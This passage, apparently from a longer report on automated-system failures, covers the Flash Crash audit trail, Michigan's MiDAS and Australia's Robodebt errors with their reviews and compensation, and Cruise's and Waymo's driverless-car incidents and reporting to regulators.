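The argument reopened in April 2015, when US authorities brought a case against Navinder Sarao, a British trader. They accused him of spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. Large false orders to sell could help explain why buyers withdrew. CME Group (2015) replied that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is a strange reading of the joint report, which places the first crisis in the E-Mini.

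Duffy told the Senate in May 2010 that CME's staff had examined activity from a period with more than 3 million system messages and found no evidence that anyone had acted improperly. The case against Sarao, brought five years later, concerned the same market. Even proof that he intended to deceive other traders would not show how much of the fall he caused.

Investigators had the full order book for the E-Mini, and for no other market, so missing records cannot explain this disagreement. The order book shows who acted first, but investigators still have to infer what the buyers would have done if the mutual fund company had waited a day, and whether a trader meant to keep an order he later cancelled. Outsiders cannot easily check those inferences because the law prohibits CME from releasing an individual's trading records.

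### Price limits and cancelled trades

Regulators changed the rules before they had determined what caused the crash. On 10 June 2010, according to a timeline by the technology company Exegy, the New York Stock Exchange began to test automatically pausing trading in any share that rose or fell by 10% within five minutes. The test first covered the companies in the S&P 500 and later about a thousand companies, along with some funds. Within a few months, the pauses had been triggered for about a dozen shares.

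In 2012, the SEC approved a more flexible system called limit up-limit down. Exchanges set a band around a share's recent price and do not allow trades outside it. With a 10% band, a $40 share could trade only between $36 and $44, which would block trades at a stub quote of a penny. If the price recovers by itself, trading can continue without a pause. Berman acknowledged that such limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause, but treating the symptom is enough for containment.

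Exchanges can also halt trading in all shares after a severe fall in the overall index, but such a halt would have suited only the first crisis of 6 May. In the second, hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed while the index was recovering.

After the market closed that day, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade made at 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 price, under their existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. This covered more than 20,000 trades, many of them based on small investors' orders. Using a single price test let the exchanges correct the trades in bulk without knowing why each had happened. But the cut-off was crude. An investor who sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while one who sold at $16.50 did not.

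The possibility that trades would be cancelled had also made the crash worse. Firms told investigators that they had worried about it while deciding whether to keep trading. Suppose a firm buys a share at $16 and sells it at $30, expecting to make $14. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it no longer has and must buy another at $40, losing $10. CME asked for uniform standards, set in advance, so that firms would know which trades would stand.

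### A single record of every order

The SEC proposed a remedy for the scattered records on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. In its final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the SEC complained that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from systems that were incomplete, inaccurate or slow. The new trail would follow every order for US-listed shares across all markets, from when a customer placed it until a broker changed or cancelled it or an exchange completed it.

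Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares through a broker. That broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends 400 shares of it to one exchange and 600 to another. Each firm reports its step to a central database. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets* explains that every customer, broker and exchange has an identifier that stays the same across markets. An investigator can therefore start from a trade on either exchange and follow the order back through both brokers to the customer.

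Investigators can put the steps in order only if the clocks that timed them agree. The SEC requires firms to synchronize the clocks they use for these reports and to record times in milliseconds or finer units. Precise timestamps alone would not let an investigator order events on two exchanges, because a clock can display the time to the millisecond and still be half a second slow.

The SEC originally wanted firms to report in real time. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* notes that the final version instead bars exchanges from requiring data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The audit trail can therefore help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it can't help anyone stop one. The delay seems reasonable, since exchanges can use price limits to contain a crash as it happens and investigators can wait until morning for the data.

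Berman claimed that with such a trail he could have given his speech a few months earlier. That may be optimistic, because his colleagues finished their interviews in mid-August, about when the data was ready. Even with faster data, they might still have had to wait for people's explanations. The trail also covers shares but not futures, where the first crisis began. Gellasch (2017), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, called for regulators to add futures data.

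Building the trail took far longer than the investigation that had shown the need for it. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the detailed plan in November 2016, and some small brokers did not have to report until December 2021. Gellasch blamed the SEC's decision to leave a public task to a group of for-profit organisations that he thought could easily obstruct it. The trail is also costly, and the SEC later approved a change in how its data is retained to save at least $20 million a year, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cost Cuts For Consolidated Audit Trail*.

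A database that links orders to customers also raises a privacy problem, because it records what individual investors buy and sell. The SEC required firms to identify the holder of an account but not the person who ultimately owns its assets. This limits the intrusion but makes it harder to recognise one person trading through several accounts. Elisse Walter, one of two commissioners who declined to support the rule because it did not go far enough, objected to this omission. The trail is now operating, but WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate* describes renewed pressure from politicians and exchanges, and a conservative SEC that may weaken it piece by piece.

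## MiDAS and Robodebt: correcting wrong decisions made in bulk

On the day of the Flash Crash, US exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades by applying a single price test. Over the following decade, two governments made wrong decisions in bulk that took them years to reverse. Michigan, using software called MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of defrauding the state's unemployment insurance. Australia, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. People complained about both systems early on, but officials dealt with the complaints one at a time.

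### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went online in 2013 at a cost of $47 million. It compared what people had told the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency with other records, such as wages reported by employers. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire. If no answer came back, the software could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

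An unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud, which requires intent to deceive. The discrepancies were often weak evidence too. Suppose a woman works through January, loses her job, and claims benefits in February and March. Her employer reports wages for the quarter and the agency's records show benefits for the same quarter, but she has done nothing wrong. The Talent Investment Agency, the state body in charge of unemployment insurance, acknowledged such cases in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The Detroit Free Press also obtained records of a fault in importing data. According to its article, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed.

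Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the supposed overpayment, so $1,000 became a debt of $5,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits while underemployed in 2013, told Northern Express that she learned of her debt from a bill for almost $9,000. The state later cleared her.

### What Michigan's review found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began reviewing the old ones the following year. Its staff looked at every case from October 2013 onwards in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. They asked whether each person had been overpaid and, if so, had meant to commit fraud. The Talent Investment Agency published the results in August 2017.

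| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS comes from the first stage of the review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. That stage covered 22,427 computer-only cases, according to a Guardian article copied in the AI Incident Database. If all of these were among the 40,195 cases, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

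Decisions that involved staff were reversed much less often, but this doesn't show that the staff prevented errors, because the program may have sent them different kinds of cases. The agency itself later judged that 44% of the decisions involving staff were still wrong.

The 85% measures only false accusations of fraud. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They no longer owed a penalty, but many may still have owed the original overpayment. The agency was reviewing its own work and had an interest in saying this, but the share of people who owed nothing was probably still much lower than 85%.

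The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action settled for $20 million in 2024, after the people involved had waited nearly nine years, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Each fortnight's benefit depended on what the person had earned in that fortnight. The department received annual earnings figures from the tax office, and for years it had compared them with its own records of people's earnings and used the mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review. Staff picked those most likely to involve an overpayment, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

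Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and was fully online by September 2016. The department now asked the person to explain the mismatch. If the person did not reply, or replied without resolving it, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the average were the person's real income.

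For example, a man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose his job and earn nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While unemployed, he receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. In this simplified system, a person can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. He has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

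1. His employer reports earnings of $26,000 for the year.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assigns him $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no job.
3. An income of $1,000 would reduce his benefit by half of $900, or $450, so the software concludes that he should have received $50 a fortnight instead of $500.
4. It multiplies the $450 by the 13 fortnights of unemployment and produces a debt of $5,850.
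5. The department adds its standard 10% penalty, bringing the debt to $6,435.

The department is now demanding back almost all of the $6,500 he received in benefits. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have averaged his pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people who need benefits for part of a year often have irregular incomes, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on.

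A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department went from contacting about 1,000 people in the last part of a limited release to sending 20,000 notices a week, reaching as many people in a week as it had previously reviewed in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and the government later added five more years.

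The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved since the department last recorded their address. The department had advised people to keep payslips for six months, then asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Its staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Other people logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

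### Appeals that corrected one case at a time

Appeals can reveal a fault in a system as well as correct individual decisions, if someone compares them. In Michigan, lawyers and advocates noticed a sharp rise in appeals by people accused of fraud. In February 2016, a state auditor's review found that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). By then, the agency had stopped making fraud findings automatically, after doing so for 22 months.

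Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from that period, about 7% of the total. Open Minds also reports that the agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. The low appeal rate is therefore not evidence that the other 93% accepted the finding. An agency that uses appeals to measure error needs to know how many people received and understood its letters. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a state audit that called for better explanations of why people were accused.

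Australians could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members set aside Robodebts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. This reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by looking for other evidence of that person's income, but it continued to average other people's incomes.

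The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier if it thought the members were wrong, but it did not. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that first-tier decisions were not public, and that an appeal would have exposed the reasoning to everyone else with a Robodebt. Each person who challenged a debt had to start from the beginning.

*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, and no manager could have read every decision herself, but somebody had to read each one to carry it out. That person could have briefly noted why the department had lost. The department could then have grouped its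 losses by cause, as Google's engineers group alarms with a common cause into one incident.

Correcting a case could help hide the fault. In early 2019, a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove she owed anything. The department could have defended the method and obtained a ruling, but instead recalculated her debt from other evidence, hoping to reach zero and end the case.

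The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions and bringing them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing such decisions and giving an independent body the power to audit automated systems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. A routine for reading tribunal decisions would help when officials have overlooked a warning, but several warnings about Robodebt had reached officials directly.

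### Warnings that officials set aside

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and claimed that no legislation was needed.

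In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media published many accounts of false debts. The department paused the online system while it made improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, they explained away the 2014 warning by falsely describing how the scheme had changed. He concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The department restarted it, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

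A law firm advised in August 2018 that the department could not rely on averaging. Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in September 2019. In November, almost three years after the public outcry, a minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averages alone. Nearly all of that delay counts as time to decide in the formula for errors before containment.

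The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. A blameless review would have been poorly suited to this case because it assumes that everyone meant well. However, key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings because investigators had compelled people to speak, and the Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors.

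### What a random sample can show

Neither agency needed to wait for appeals to learn how often it was wrong. It could have chosen some decisions at random, asked staff to work out the right answer in each, and used the share of errors as an estimate for the whole. The number of cases required is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here, e is the margin of error and p is the true error rate. The value 1.96 keeps the estimate within the margin in about 95% of samples. Nobody knows p in advance, so statisticians usually set it at 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 cases after rounding up.

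The total number of decisions barely affects the sample size needed. Adjusting for the total reduces the sample from 385 cases to 381 for Michigan's 40,195 computer-only findings and to 384 for Australia's 866,857 mismatches. At half an hour per case, one employee could check 385 cases in about five weeks.

If Michigan had taken such a sample of its automatic findings, it would probably have found that about 327 of them, or 85%, were false accusations. The margin of error falls to less than 4 points at that rate, so the agency could have been fairly confident that the true figure was between 81% and 89%. A much smaller sample would have been enough to act on. If 25 out of 30 random findings were wrong, the true error rate would very probably be above 60%, and no agency could defend fraud accusations that were wrong that often.

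The cases reviewed to estimate the error rate have to be chosen at random. Michigan's first batch of 22,427 cases was nearly sixty times larger than necessary, but its error rate was 8 percentage points higher than the final one. The agency may have reviewed the clearest mistakes first, or its reviewers may have become stricter. Appeals are a worse guide to the error rate, since people are more likely to appeal if they are innocent, have kept their records or can find a lawyer.

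An overall sample can also miss a fault that affects a small group. If a fifth of the cases involve one type of benefit, a sample of 385 will contain about 77 of them, and the margin of error for that group grows to about 11 percentage points. The agency would need a separate sample to judge whether the software was safe for those people.

Sampling works only if the reviewers apply the right test. An official who believed that averaging was lawful could have checked 385 Robodebts, confirmed that the software had divided correctly and reported no errors. The Ombudsman came close to this when he examined the system's rules and concluded that they reflected the law. A reviewer who required evidence of actual fortnightly income would have found that many debts were unsupported. For a legal error of this kind, one well-reasoned tribunal decision could reveal more than a large sample, because its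 reasoning applied to every debt calculated the same way.

A high error rate justifies halting a system, because the next decision is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't identify the people the system has already wronged. In the Michigan example, the agency would know the names of 327 people it had falsely accused, but only that there were roughly 33,800 others. It would still have to decide what to do about all of them.

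### Reviewing each case or reversing them all

Michigan reviewed every case, which let it distinguish fraud from mistakes and keep any overpayments that were genuine. But people had to wait until 2016 or 2017 for a decision on an accusation that might date from 2013.

In May 2020, the Australian government announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what people had paid, without first establishing how much each person owed. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. (These and later sums for Robodebt are in Australian dollars.)

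One objection to bulk cancellation is that some of the debts were valid. People who had under-reported their earnings could keep money that others in the same position had repaid after an ordinary review. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) supports this point. It includes a category for people whose debts, when the department recalculated them using other evidence, were at least as large as the amount it had recovered.

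However, the government cannot always prove that a real debt exists, and the department had collected these debts without proof. To recover the valid ones, it would have had to obtain old payslips or employers' records for each person, work that Robodebt was designed to avoid. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts would have been too small to be worth collecting if the department had obtained those records.

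A rough calculation shows how many of the debts would have to be valid for checking to pay for itself. The later compensation settlement allows up to $60 million to administer the claims of about 125,000 people, or $480 each. If checking an old debt cost the same, and the average debt was $1,960, the government would recover more than it spent only if at least about a quarter of the debts were valid. The real threshold could be well above or below that, because compensation claims are a different task and $60 million is a ceiling. If staff could settle each case in half an hour from records they already had, the government would recover more than it spent even if only a few per cent of the debts were valid.

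This calculation leaves out the harm that the delay does to people who owe nothing. An agency can avoid some of that harm by immediately stopping all collection and returning the money, then issuing a new demand only where it has evidence. Michigan could also have cancelled the fraud penalties in bulk and reviewed only the overpayments, because it had accused people of fraud automatically, without examining their intentions. Some people who had committed fraud would have escaped a penalty, but most of the people whom the program alone accused had not committed it.

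A deadline is another compromise. In a US case with no automated system at its centre, the Education Department agreed in 2022 to decide claims from student borrowers who said their colleges had deceived them. More than 250,000 people applied in the five months before a court gave the agreement final approval. The department had promised them decisions by 28 January 2026 but decided only about 60,000 of their claims by then. Under the agreement, everyone still waiting became entitled to full relief, as IBTimes UK's *450K Borrowers Win Debt Relief After Years of Limbo* reports. The department objected that paying unexamined claims was unfair to taxpayers, but it lost in court. A rule like this gives an agency time to find invalid claims and protects claimants from delay by granting them relief if the agency misses the deadline.

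### Compensation for Robodebt

Refunds did not compensate people for the years they spent without the money or for the distress of dealing with debt collectors. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first settlement of $112 million, including legal costs, in a class action on behalf of 648,000 people. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the settlement was for interest.

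The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The lawyers went back to court in 2024, arguing that the first settlement was unfair in light of the new evidence, and the government agreed to a second settlement worth $548.5 million. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. By then, Robodebt had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

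Of the $548.5 million, $475 million is for compensation, and claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The court notice proposed fixed payments of $750 to $1,750 for people who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging or had paid more than a later recalculation justified. They do not have to prove any further loss. Others who choose a fixed payment must show that the debt harmed them and would receive less. An individual assessment can take account of lost income, illness and other harm, with up to $50,000 for personal injury.

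Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the scheme, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It does not expect to start paying individual assessments until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A person with a serious injury would therefore wait at least a year longer than someone who accepts a fixed payment. Using both methods seems reasonable, since most claimants can be paid quickly and only those with larger losses need a detailed review. But both groups draw on the same fixed fund, so an individual award may be less than the person's actual loss if total claims are too high.

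The litigation funder that helped pay for the Robodebt class action sought $71.25 million of the compensation. It went to the appeals court over its payout in August 2026, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

To keep the compensation from causing new benefit errors, the government also promised legislation to stop the benefits system from counting it as income. Counting it could have reduced what some claimants received from Centrelink. Recipients must still report changes in their savings, including increases from the compensation.

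People had to register by May 2026 to receive anything. About 125,000 did, less than a fifth of the 648,000 in the original class action, although some of the others were not eligible. The administrators needed to know which payment each person wanted, but the government already had records of whose debts it had averaged and who had paid. It could have offered everyone in the first group the lowest fixed payment without requiring them to answer another letter.

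## Cruise, 2023: reporting a driverless-car crash

An engineer at Cruise, a driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), worked out what happened in the worst part of a serious crash in about six hours, whereas Australian officials defended Robodebt for almost three years after the public outcry. Cruise got into trouble over what it told regulators and reporters afterward.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and drove off. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived.

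### Why the car moved again

The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the car's movement to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software lost track of the woman when she fell out of view of the lidar, which detects objects with laser light. It mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. It also did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the curb.

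The most important mistake was treating a frontal collision as a minor side collision. The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but Cruise's software was supposed to pull over after a minor side collision to clear the road. Pulling over is sensible after most scrapes, since a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash, but it is dangerous if the software hasn't located the injured person.

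The car dragged the woman at 7.7 miles an hour according to Exponent, and at 7 to 7.5 according to regulators. At 7.7, a car covers 20 feet in under two seconds. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could advise its cars, but one of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over" when he saw it. The software could have kept the car moving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a safe place to stop, but the car stopped early because it detected interference with a tire.

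### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video from the car. It showed the Nissan hitting the woman and the Cruise car's first impact with her, but ended before the car dragged her. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives concentrated on correcting them. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters, which it believed at the time, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

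Better evidence was already coming in. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and his photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14, but Cruise's software did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. At 3:45, the director of systems integrity worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees.

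More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. Despite the four-hour delay in finding the full video, engineers reconstructed the crash quickly and had charted the car's path by noon.

### What regulators saw and heard

At the 6:45 meeting, the leaders decided not to correct their public statement. Cruise's staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop". On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to answer.

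Cruise planned to treat regulators differently. Staff would play them the full video and answer any questions, an approach they described as letting the video speak for itself. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened when they tried this on 3 October.

| Time | Audience | The video | Was the dragging discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | No |
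| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | Kept cutting out; presenter also paused it at the impact and did not resume | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Disputed: the DMV said it ended at the first stop | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Not shown; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered it | No |
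| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Played clearly, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

In the last meeting, a fire official immediately asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. So the video could reveal the dragging if it played properly, but Cruise was relying on officials to notice something it already knew. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". In a second-hand account, an employee later told Quinn Emanuel that someone who attended the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

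Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed a written crash report an hour later. The instructions called for details from before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it for approval to lawyers who did know, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

A week later, the same paralegal asked colleagues for updates, "in particular" on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her health. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to. By then, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

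### Poor communication and lack of candour

Some of these failures came from poor internal communication. The software did not alert anyone to the most important video, and the person writing the reports was cut off from the people who understood the crash. Cruise could have fixed both problems with better procedures. But the leaders who did not correct the false statement knew the facts, as did the staff who waited for regulators to ask. Senior leaders had discussed the dragging almost eight hours before Cruise filed its first report, so faster analysis would not have helped.

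Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead the regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. Koopman (2024) used the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports to reconstruct the crash, and points out that both reports excluded Cruise's safety engineering and operational safety practices from their scope.

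Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the SEC were also investigating. Cruise had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case, and the commission eventually set the penalty at $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November, in a deferred-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, although it does not establish what each employee meant to do.

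### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its written reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has applied to driverless cars since 2021. A company must report a qualifying crash if its automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Without the 30-second rule, a company could leave out a crash in which the software switched off just before impact.

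In 2023, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They also had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives them five days. The five-day deadline also covers crashes in which an airbag inflates, and companies report less serious crashes monthly. (AI-specific laws set their own deadlines for other kinds of incident.)

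NHTSA also stopped requiring scheduled updates when there is nothing new, and monthly reports from companies that have had no crashes. It added a property-damage threshold for minor crashes and removed most of the requirements for different companies to report the same crash. These changes save work, and five days should allow a more complete account than one. But NHTSA may learn later about a dangerous fault in cars that are still on the road. More time would probably not have improved Cruise's first report, since the company already had the fact it left out.

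NHTSA warns that totals in its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same crash with different details. A drop in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may be due to the new reporting threshold rather than safer driving. To compare companies, an analyst would also need to know how far each one's cars had driven.

The order covers crashes, so it misses dangerous driving that doesn't hit anything. In January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and left her with minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) attributes the investigation to a report made under the order. But the agency learned from the news that Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses without hitting anyone,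 according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

### A fault in every car

Driverless cars running the same software will tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas a human driver who misjudges a collision does not make other drivers more likely to do the same. On the afternoon after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare combination of events.

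He had some basis for this, because Cruise's cars had previously driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But Cruise had not yet fixed the software, so the same thing could have happened to another person trapped under a car. Its driverless cars stayed on the road in San Francisco for another three weeks, until the DMV suspended the company's permits. Within days, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere.

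In early November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. A recall is a company's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a driverless fleet can be a software update. Cruise said its update would have kept the car still on 2 October. The company could correct all 950 vehicles with one change, while a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

A fleet can also test a repair quickly. Suppose its cars fail in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus. If 3,000 encounters pass without a failure after the repair, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate has fallen. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could reach that number in a week or two. But someone has to check each encounter, and the cars need to meet buses in the conditions that caused the earlier failures.

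### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of the company's cars stopped and then drove on. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move the car while children were still boarding.

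As with Knight's fault, an old function became dangerous when programmers changed something around it. This fault was harder to see because the cars usually behaved properly and a mistake produced no crash.

Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, a safety committee decided to send out an urgent update. Waymo began installing it 6 days later, on 5 November, and released it in stages over 12 days, reaching every car by 17 November. Its safety board decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December. Eight days earlier, the head of NHTSA's defects office had asked in an email whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

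Waymo could have reduced the risk without understanding the fault by keeping its cars off the road when children were travelling. The Austin school district in Texas asked for this in November, but Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in the district. If so, a pause could have put some passengers into cars with worse drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals alone don't show which are safer.

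Waymo has since accepted a similar restriction for a different fault. In a recall report, Waymo (2026) describes restricting its cars' freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes of problems around construction zones. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

### Violations after the update

By late November 2025, the Austin district had documented 19 violations. Five came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January, the count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the cars in those five November violations may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the violations in January.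 Bus cameras recorded the violations, so the district had evidence that did not depend on Waymo.

At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

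The software update could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, though Waymo might have designed the car to stay put when its sensors contradicted the assistant. The board can only recommend changes. It had not yet determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

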